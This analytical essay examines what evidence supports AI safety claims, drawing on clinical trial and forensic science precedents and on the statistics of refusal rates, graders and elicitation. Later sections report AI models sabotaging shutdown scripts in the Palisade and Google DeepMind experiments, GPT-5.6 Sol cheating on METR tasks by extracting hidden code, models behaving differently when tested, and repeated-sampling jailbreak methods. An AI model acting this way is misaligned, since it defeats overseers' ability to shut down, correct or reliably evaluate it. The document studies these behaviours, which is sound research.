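Fifteen of the trials had no public report, but this explains only part of the gap. Among the 86 trials that did have one, public sources gave complete results for 45% of outcomes, while study reports gave them for 87%. The share of trials with a public report rose from 71% for those from the early 1990s to 93% for those from 2005 to 2010, but even in the later period, public reports gave complete results for fewer than half of the outcomes.

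The sample was not random, because manufacturers supplied the reports voluntarily and the institute did not receive a full report for 167 of the 268 trials it wanted. Wieseler and colleagues also did not count how often the extra information would have changed a conclusion, but other research shows that it can. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of the antidepressant reboxetine in which published data overstated the benefit over a placebo by up to 115%. They also cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judged 38 of them positive. Companies published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 registered trials positive.

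A fixed reporting form can make trial reporting more complete, even without the full report. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared the registry entries and journal articles for 202 trials. Of the registry entries, 99% reported serious adverse events completely, compared with 63% of the articles.

Study reports and registry entries are still summaries, however, and all of these comparisons assume that the trial took place as described. John Carlisle, an anesthetist, tested that assumption on 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020, looking for signs such as copied blocks of data and impossible values. *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that 73 trials (14%) contained false data and that Carlisle judged 43 (8%) to be fatally flawed "zombie"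 trials.

Carlisle detected false data far more often in trials with individual patient data. Of the 153 such trials, Carlisle found false data in 67 (44%) and classed 40 (26%) as zombies. Of the 373 trials without it, Carlisle found false data in 6 (2%) and classed 3 (1%) as zombies. The journal did not choose at random which authors to ask for patient data, so the gap may partly reflect which trials it selected. Still, a gap this large suggests that Carlisle missed many false trials in the second group because a reviewer can detect so little from a summary. The 2% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of false trials.

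Summaries can sometimes expose false data. In a randomized trial, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, and a table of patients' average ages and weights is enough to test this. In 2012 Carlisle used such tables to show that one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have used proper randomization. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. But data checks cannot show why the numbers are wrong. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* describes the 26% of trials as entirely fabricated, a stronger claim than "fatally flawed". *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues more carefully that only an investigation can separate fraud from honest error. In an AI evaluation, the full set of transcripts is the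 closest thing to patient-level data.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

Reviewers of a drug want to know the size of an effect, while a court usually wants to know whether to believe one result, such as a match between a suspect's fingerprint and a mark at a crime scene. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), examines several methods that compare evidence from a crime scene with a sample from a known source, including comparisons of fingerprints, bite marks, shoe prints, marks on bullets and DNA mixtures. The report distinguishes between whether a method is valid in general and whether its use in a particular case is valid.

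A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. A fingerprint method is repeatable if an examiner who sees the same pair of prints twice reaches the same answer, and reproducible if different examiners agree. It is accurate if the answers are correct, which researchers can check only with prints whose source they already know. Validity as applied means that the examiner in the case was able to use the method reliably and did so. A court needs both kinds of validity, because the answer can be wrong if the method doesn't work or if the examiner made a mistake.

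PCAST insisted on measured error rates and did not accept experience, training or professional agreement as substitutes, because an examiner who wrongly matches a print in a real case may never find out. A large fingerprint study for the FBI gave examiners pairs of prints with known answers and found about one false match in 600 comparisons of prints from different people. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as about one in 300.

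The number of comparisons matters even when examiners make no errors, as PCAST pointed out in an addendum. Examiners with a true error rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 comparisons without an error (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect record in a test of that size can't rule out an error rate near 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 comparisons without an error.

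Some forensic scientists objected that PCAST treated the upper limit of an error rate as the rate itself. They also argued that an average over many examiners should not be applied to the examiner in a particular case. The second objection has some merit, since a skilled examiner may do much better than average, but without a measured rate for that examiner the court has little else to rely on. PCAST also invited critics, including the US Department of Justice, to submit any well-designed studies it had missed on the methods it found lacking. The department eventually replied that it had none.

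### DNA mixtures and the public record

PCAST considered whether methods had been tested well enough. A later review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, also examined whether outsiders could see the tests. That review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), covers samples that contain DNA from more than one person. Laboratories can now detect the DNA in a few skin cells, so a swab from a gun or a door handle often picks up several people's DNA. It can be hard to tell whose is whose, or even how many people contributed.

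Analysts therefore use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if the suspect did not. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1.

When NIST published a draft of the review in 2021, it said in the announcement that there was "not enough publicly available data" to independently assess how reliable these methods are. The final version retains that criticism. Few laboratories publish their validation studies, which test a method on samples with known contributors. Those that do may leave out the number of samples or the ratios the software produced. Journal articles often lack the same details.

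In response, several laboratories invited the NIST team to examine their studies in private, but the team declined. Butler and colleagues argue that a private review would only have replaced trust in the laboratory with trust in the NIST authors who had seen its data. That is a little severe, since an independent reviewer might well notice errors that a laboratory had missed, but readers would still have had no new way to check the result themselves.

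The final version also explains that no sample has a single correct likelihood ratio to check an answer against, because the ratio depends on the analyst's assumptions and the software's model. Butler and colleagues concluded that they could not have given an overall verdict on the ratios' reliability even with more public data. Outsiders with the data could still check whether the software generally gives high ratios to people who contributed to a sample and low ones to people who didn't. Publication is similarly limited as a way to check the judgement that an AI model's risk is "low".

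In one recent proficiency test, laboratories analyzed a mixture of DNA from four people. Their estimates of the number of contributors ranged from three to five, and their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸. Seven results wrongly excluded a person who had contributed. Some of the spread arose because the laboratories used different software and compared different hypotheses. Most proficiency tests are much easier, often with plenty of DNA from only two people, and participants generally do well on them. Butler and colleagues therefore reject using an overall success rate to support the result in a particular case. To rely on a result from a four-person mixture with little DNA, an analyst needs validation data from similar mixtures.

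### The Forensic Statistical Tool

Validation data can also mislead if the laboratory later changes the software. New York City's medical examiner developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to calculate likelihood ratios. A state commission approved it based on the laboratory's own validation study, which used 439 DNA mixtures from two or three known people. The laboratory used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years, it refused to let defense experts examine the source code, even if a court ordered them to keep the code confidential.

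In 2016 a federal judge finally gave a defense team access to the program's code. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues) recounts that the experts found a function that the laboratory had not described in its publications or testimony. The laboratory had put the program into service in April 2011, quickly withdrawn it for maintenance, and brought it back in June with changes that it did not report to the commission. One of the laboratory's directors later said that the modification didn't affect the program's methodology and so did not need to be submitted. In October 2017 the judge unsealed the code at the request of ProPublica, a news organization, which then published it.

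The program compared DNA at 15 locations where people carry different variants. At each location, the hidden function added up how common the sample's variants were in the population. If the total reached 97% in any of four ethnic groups, the program ignored that location. The program multiplied the ratios from the remaining locations, so ignoring one that favored the suspect made the evidence against the suspect look stronger. Suppose 14 locations give a combined ratio of 50, but the last gives 0.1 because the suspect's variants there are missing from the sample. The full ratio is 5, which the laboratory called "limited" support for the suspect's presence. Without the last location, the ratio is 50, which the laboratory called "moderate" support.

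To measure the function's effect, Matthews and colleagues then ran the program on the laboratory's own 439 mixtures, once with the function on and once with it off. The function removed data from 104 of them (23.7%). The researchers also chose 40 affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. The verbal label changed in 115 of these (0.4%). According to the paper, five correct exclusions became false inclusions, and four false inclusions became correct exclusions.

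Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results toward including innocent people, based on a plot of all four ratios that the program calculates for each comparison, one per ethnic group. The laboratory reported only the lowest ratio, and the paper's table of those ratios gives the conclusion less support. It contains 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off, because five results moved in each direction. The function did make some errors look stronger, since nine false inclusions reached at least "moderate" support with it on, compared with five with it off. The evidence clearly shows that the laboratory made an undisclosed change that could affect individual defendants, but not that the change increased the number of innocent people the program implicated. Readers can correct the paper's conclusion only because it includes the full table.

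Each artifact made a different discovery possible. The published articles described a method without the function. A defense team obtained the validation data in 2012, as a printout it had to scan and partly transcribe, but the data gave no direct sign that the program in use had changed. The code exposed the function, and running the code on the data showed how often the function mattered. The version from before the change has never been released, so Matthews and colleagues had to imitate it by switching the function off. Code that runs an AI evaluation can contain similar rules, such as one for dropping failed runs.

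### Source, activity and offence

A DNA result can be correct without answering the question at issue. In 1998, Cook and colleagues, who worked in British forensic science, proposed sorting the propositions in a criminal case into three levels. Source-level propositions concern where a trace came from, such as whether the blood on a jacket is the victim's. Activity-level propositions concern what somebody did, such as whether the jacket's owner hit the victim. Offence-level propositions concern whether the defendant committed the crime, which also involves matters such as intent and self-defense. Later authors added a sub-source level for DNA, because an analyst may know whose DNA is in a sample without knowing whether it came from blood or skin.

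Each step up needs more information. To move from whose blood it is to whether the suspect struck the blow, an expert has to consider how blood lands on clothing during a fight and how else it might have got there. Only the court can decide whether the suspect committed the offence. *Interpreting small quantities of DNA* discusses real cases and warns that the evidence about the source of DNA may be overwhelming while the evidence on the questions before the jury is not.

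More sensitive laboratory tests have made this problem worse because they are more likely to detect DNA that was transferred indirectly. A person can pick up someone else's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object that the other person never touched. The likelihood ratio doesn't reflect when or how the DNA arrived. Butler and colleagues note that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch may produce very similar ratios, although the bloodstain may be much more informative about the crime.

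AI safety claims have comparable levels: what the model answered, whether the answer would help someone make a weapon, and whether the model is too dangerous to release. A developer can run more tests, just as a laboratory can use more sensitive equipment, and become nearly certain about the lowest level without learning much about the other two.

### What carries over to AI

Rating each claim separately transfers easily to system cards, since one card can contain both strong and weak evidence. The concern about publication bias also applies. The antidepressant figures show that individually accurate articles can together give a false picture, and a reader of a system card generally cannot tell how many tests the developer ran and left out. The distinction between foundational and applied validity is useful for programs that grade AI responses. A grading program that agreed with human graders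 on last year's models may fail on a new model that writes differently, so an evaluator should measure its error rate again.

Medical researchers randomize because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it at the same time. AI testers can copy a model exactly, so with the right access they can compare the same model with and without a safeguard thousands of times at little cost. The test of the Forensic Statistical Tool worked this way and didn't need a control group of other programs. For causal claims about a safeguard, a well-run comparison can be better than a randomized trial, but it can't supply a representative sample. Medical researchers can describe the patients who will use a drug fairly well, whereas nobody can list the harmful requests that people will invent next year. Indirectness is therefore probably a more serious weakness than imprecision in most AI tests.

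AI models also go out of date much faster than drugs. The Cochrane review of oseltamivir appeared 11 years after the company-backed analysis that prompted it, and was still useful because doctors were prescribing the same molecule. Wieseler and colleagues could argue for releasing reports from as far back as 1989 for a similar reason. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Tests of the earlier model are only indirect evidence about the later one, and a five-year dispute over access, like the one in New York, would last longer than almost any current model stays in commercial use. Artifacts released late can still show whether a developer's past claims were honest, but they help little in deciding whether to trust its latest system.

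A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Patients can change their behavior when they know which treatment they received, and forensic examiners can do so when they know they are being tested. Trial designers therefore hide who received the real drug, and a crime laboratory can mix test samples into an examiner's ordinary work. Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem for AI models, because a model that recognizes the test requests and refuses them for that reason may do so every time. Even 3,000 runs without a harmful answer would then be weak evidence about its behavior in ordinary use. The calculation that puts an upper limit of 0.1% on an examiner's error rate after 3,000 correct answers assumes that the examiner treats the test like a real case. A tester would need separate evidence that a model does the same, such as similar results on requests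 that it cannot distinguish from those of real users.

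## What an aggregate score supports

PCAST's calculation for error-free fingerprint examiners also works for AI test results. When a developer has released only a score and the number of runs, a reader can do little else.

### Zero failures in 300 runs

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 harmful requests and reports no harmful answers. If the model fails independently on each request with probability p, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce a result with no failures less than 5% of the time.

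The limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs, the limit is about 3/300, or 1%.

A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 470,000 runs. Such a low limit can matter for a popular service. If people send it 100,000 harmful requests a day, it would give 1,000 harmful answers at a 1% failure rate, compared with one at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

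When a model fails on some requests, the number of failures and the sample size give a range for its true failure rate. A 99% refusal rate on 1,000 requests means ten harmful answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the developer tested only 100 requests and got the same refusal rate, the interval would extend to 5.4%. Small differences between models can also be due to chance. If a second model gives 15 harmful answers to the same 1,000 requests, the gap of five is about what two equally safe models would typically show.

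### Repeated and related requests

The 300 runs might consist of 30 requests sent ten times each. If the model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again, so the repeats add less information than new requests would. A standard formula for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per request, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same request. Repeats are as informative as new requests if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so the effective sample is 30 and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 10%. With ρ at 0.5, the effective sample is about 55 and the limit is about 5.5%.

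The same problem arises if the developer writes 30 requests and has a program reword each one ten times. If no run fails, a reader can't estimate ρ, because there are no failures to check for clustering on particular requests. Without more information, the cautious choice is to count distinct requests instead of runs.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The rule of three also assumes that the judge flags every harmful answer. The share it actually flags is its sensitivity. If a judge with 70% sensitivity flags nothing in 300 runs, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

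False alarms are usually a bigger problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the rate that an imperfect judge will report on average. It adds the harmful answers the judge catches to the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

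true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 responses, or 2%. If its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 99%, the corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01), or about 1.4%. About ten of the flags are false alarms, and the other ten are correct flags from about 14 harmful responses. With 98% specificity, the corrected rate is zero, because the judge would flag 20 responses even if all 1,000 were harmless. With 99.9% specificity, the corrected rate is about 2.7%.

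Specificity matters so much here because nearly all the responses are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% would only lower the estimated true rate from 1.4% to 1.1%. Measuring specificity accurately enough also takes a lot of work. If human reviewers check 100 harmless responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged one, the estimated specificity is 99%, but the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With that much uncertainty, an observed 2% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 2.8%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 2%.

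### The number of attempts

Two models with the same average failure rate can pose very different risks. Suppose both give harmful answers 1% of the time. The first always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others, while the second has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. An attacker who tries each request 392 times, as in one published attack, will still get harmful answers to only 1% of requests from the first model, but to about 98% from the second, because 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

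Developers face a similar choice when they test for dangerous abilities. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass such a task about 65% of the time.

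Google DeepMind changed this choice after publishing a result. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. Stein-Perlman reports that the company first gave a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the corrected score as 0.73 and explains only that the company recalculated it "using METR's methodology". The card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, which fits the old score much better than the new one.

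Google concluded that the model remained below its danger threshold for AI research. It reached the same conclusion in August about a newer model, which scored 0.96 (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). Both conclusions may be right, since RE-Bench covers only some of the skills involved in AI research. But Google compares its results with internal alert thresholds, so a reader of the May card cannot tell how much closer to those thresholds a score of 0.73 is than a score of 0.15.

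Stein-Perlman argues that allowing several attempts gives a more realistic measure, because people can often retry and keep the best result. This argument is convincing for many RE-Bench tasks, such as making a program run faster, where the user can measure which attempt worked best. It is less convincing for laboratory advice, because a novice may not recognize the best of ten answers.

A difference in attempts doesn't always favor the developer. Google's Deep Think card compares models' scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Deep Think got one attempt at each problem, while the other models' scores were the best of 32. Deep Think still scored 60.7%, against 31.6% for the next best model. But "one attempt" is ambiguous, because Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers.

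### Elicitation

Two testers can also get very different scores from the same model. On a subset of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset, which differs from Anthropic's score for that model by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models differ from each other.

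Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allows that the company might have had a good reason. The scores can't show whether the elicitation was weaker, because a different time limit or scoring method could also explain the gap. Because poor elicitation can lower a score, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Unless the developer describes its elicitation, the score is best treated as a lower bound, and the true figure may be far higher. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%.

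### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains a time horizon as the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time. Task length is the time a person needs, which ranges from a few minutes to a day across the test's more than 100 coding tasks.

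GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating it had detected.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
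| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment has a drawback. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. The two higher estimates also extend far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

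METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If METR had published only the result of its usual rule, a reader would have seen an estimate of 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. That interval covers the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks and runs, but not from how to count cheating.

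### Selective reporting

A score can also mislead if the developer calculated many and published only the highest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found in 2025 that companies had tested multiple variants of their models to do well on particular benchmarks. If a company tests several equally good variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be above their true average by luck.

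STREAM describes this as a possible future problem for safety tests, and it would greatly affect the rule of three. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of having no failures in 300 independent runs. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one has no failures is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The developer could then release that version and accurately report zero failures in 300 runs. A reader would need to know about the other 19 versions to interpret the result. A fresh test of the chosen version would also solve the problem.

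### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often compare models, safeguards and attack methods by their attack success rates. This rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack eventually gets a harmful answer, not the share of individual attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

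They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

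Their main example of the first problem comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. The older method took 500 steps to refine a string of text added to each request, then collected one response. The new method left the request unchanged and collected eight responses under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring program selected the most promising of these 392 responses, and the attack counted as successful if a judge considered that response harmful.

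The 89% is therefore roughly the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while the 31% is the chance of success in a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that tries 392 of the older method's 500 strings on each request. The newer method might still do better, but we can't tell from the published rates.

They also tested how much the settings mattered, using two Llama 2 models and 100 requests. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave many others a small chance where they had had almost none, and repeated tries turned these small chances into successes.

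In another experiment, a Llama 2 model received each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with no attack applied, and gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. An earlier study of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, if an attack gets 50 tries, its success rate needs to beat that of plain repetition before the result can be credited to the method.

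A comparison can also mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other because its errors differ. It flags 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones from the first system, compared with 76% and 16% from the second. One group of researchers noticed a similar problem in practice, where their judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

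The experiments used old models, and repeated tries may help an attacker much less against current ones. But the argument does not depend on the size of the effect, because more tries cannot lower the chance of at least one success. The argument applies only to comparisons of rates, so a red team looking for a single example of harmful behavior can try as many times as it likes.

### The STREAM reporting standard

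Developers could resolve many of these uncertainties by describing their tests more fully. STREAM has 28 reporting items for chemical and biological tests, divided into six groups. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

| Group | What a report should include | What this helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, results that would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question | Whether the test is relevant to the claimed risk |
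| Test construction and grading | Number and type of questions, grading method, and any comparison of an automated judge with other graders | Sample size and judge error |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and prompting methods | Whether the developer got the model to show its full ability |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | The effects of chance and repeated attempts |
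| Baseline | Human scores and how the developer obtained them, or another comparison | Whether a score is high or low |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would falsify them, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements | Whether the results support the decision |

STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the test itself, so a developer could meet every item by describing a poor test well. A developer can also leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report. The item on automated judges would not always supply enough information for the correction formula, which needs sensitivity and specificity separately. If a report gives only a single figure for overall agreement with human graders, that figure combines the two.

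Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring each benchmark separately. Some of the 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark. The best-reported benchmark for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to it. The best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. Of the 23 items, 16 were at least partly met in one or more of the reports, but only eight were fully met in any of them.

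The developers could therefore make their reports much better by copying one another. On the virology test, for example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. None of the three gave a sample question or fully described its elicitation. Readers could not tell whether a better tester would have got a much higher score, as METR did with Sonnet 3.6.

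All three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the most detailed. Other developers probably reported less at the time. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the scores may understate current practice. A newer proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), combines a reporting framework with data from the runs and information about each benchmark.

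### Verdicts by type of claim

Readers can occasionally detect a false score with arithmetic. For example, a developer that runs 50 requests once each cannot get a refusal rate of 99%, because each request changes the rate by two percentage points. Otherwise, a claim that rests on a score alone remains stated only. The verdicts below assume that the developer reported the score and sample size honestly.

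| Type of claim | What the score and sample size support | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Weak support, because a few reported failures could all be judge errors | One genuine transcript |
| Rate | A margin of error for this test, if the runs are independent and the judge is accurate | Number of distinct requests, attempts per request, and the judge's error rates |
| Comparison | Whether chance could explain the gap, if the tests were otherwise the same | Evidence that both systems had the same requests, attempts and elicitation, and that the judge was equally accurate on both |
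| Causal | Nothing from one score, and only a difference from two | Evidence that the safeguard was the only thing that changed |
| Absence | An upper limit on the failure rate in this test, but never proof of absence | Full elicitation details, and tests under other conditions |
| Adequacy | No support without a threshold and a threat model | Both of these, and evidence that the test reflects the real risk |

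## What prompts and scoring rules support

When a developer publishes the prompts and the rubric along with a score, readers can see what the model was asked and what counted as a failure. The prompts include any system instructions and, in tests of AI agents, the fictional emails and messages the model reads. This moves a claim from "stated only" to "inspected", though readers still don't know how the model answered.

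### What a reader can check

Suppose the developer with the 99% refusal rate releases all 1,000 requests, and a reader finds that only 20 of them are about weapons. With a 99% refusal rate, the model gave ten harmful answers. If all ten were about weapons, the model would have failed on half of the weapons requests, so the reader can learn little from the overall rate about how the model handles them. The reader might also find that every request is in English, or that many would be harmless if a nurse or a locksmith made them.

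Anyone can also give other models the same requests. If an old model with little safety training refuses 99% of them too, the test is too easy to show that the new model is unusually safe. If the new model is public, outsiders can rerun the test on it as well.

Rubrics need equally close reading. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) includes the instructions given to AI judges. Each judge read a conversation in which a model had refused its operator's orders on ethical grounds, and had to say whether the model followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "noncompliant". According to the prompt, the developer would use conversations with this label to discourage similar behavior in future models. Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 attempts. Some Claude judges reasoned that a model that refused an unethical order was complying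 with Anthropic's guidelines. The rubric did not rule out this reading.

A stricter rubric, which defined any refusal or delay as noncompliance, cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%. But the judge then gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, so it was right only about 18% of the time. Wrong labels under the original rubric fell to 16.7% when the sentence about training said that the developer would train against "compliant" conversations instead. A reader who knew only that an AI judge had scored the conversations would have had no reason to suspect that the results depended on the rubric and the sentence about training.

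### The shutdown-resistance experiments

In July 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that some models had sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Each model worked through simple math problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave its work unfinished, or disable the shutdown script and continue. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

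Palisade had not told o3 to allow the shutdown, so it added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. With that instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted, with or without it. Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shut down could not finish the problems. Palisade then tried more explicit wording, which reduced resistance but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when told to allow it with the task unfinished.

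Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find the cause. The team did not yet have Palisade's code, so it rebuilt the test from the transcripts Palisade had released. It also scored runs more strictly. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas Google DeepMind counted a run as noncompliant unless the model immediately requested the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. The stricter rule probably explains much of why Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in Palisade's test but only 84% of the time in Google DeepMind's.

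| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The wording that raised compliance from 84% to 100% both gave allowing shutdown priority over everything else and told the model to keep requesting problems. Google DeepMind added the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise may therefore come from explaining what counted as compliance. With the new prompts, neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective in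 Google DeepMind's version of the test.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a later Palisade study, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, so a reader needs to know where each piece of text appeared as well as its wording.

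The philosopher David Thorstad's critique of the research, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives some of the rates for individual models (Thorstad, 2026). Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Including the instruction in the user's message reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when instructed to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

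A small outside replication supports both Palisade's and Google DeepMind's results. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety training programs, a participant tested o4-mini with Palisade's code and scoring rule. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modeled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in 0 of 100 runs, though by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%. Because the project used Palisade's scoring rule, Google DeepMind's stricter rule can't explain the lower rate.

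### What the rewording showed about the cause

Some models did sabotage a shutdown mechanism, and the replication produced new examples with the released code. The dispute is about why the models did it.

Google DeepMind attributes the behavior to unclear instructions about which task came first, and sees its results as evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake should also have resisted shutdown after finishing the problems, or when it learned that a newer model would replace it. Palisade had found that models resisted more when the prompt said they would "never run again", but Palisade's instructions set priorities less clearly. Google DeepMind accepts that models could still have a mild preference for survival, and says the test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

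Critics commenting on Google DeepMind's post replied that they weren't only worried about survival for its own sake, since a system with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown: it can't complete the task once it is off. On this view, the rewording shows that today's models give explicit orders more weight than this reason, which is not very reassuring if developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers answered that a model that follows such orders is much safer than one with its own goal that persists whatever the prompt says.

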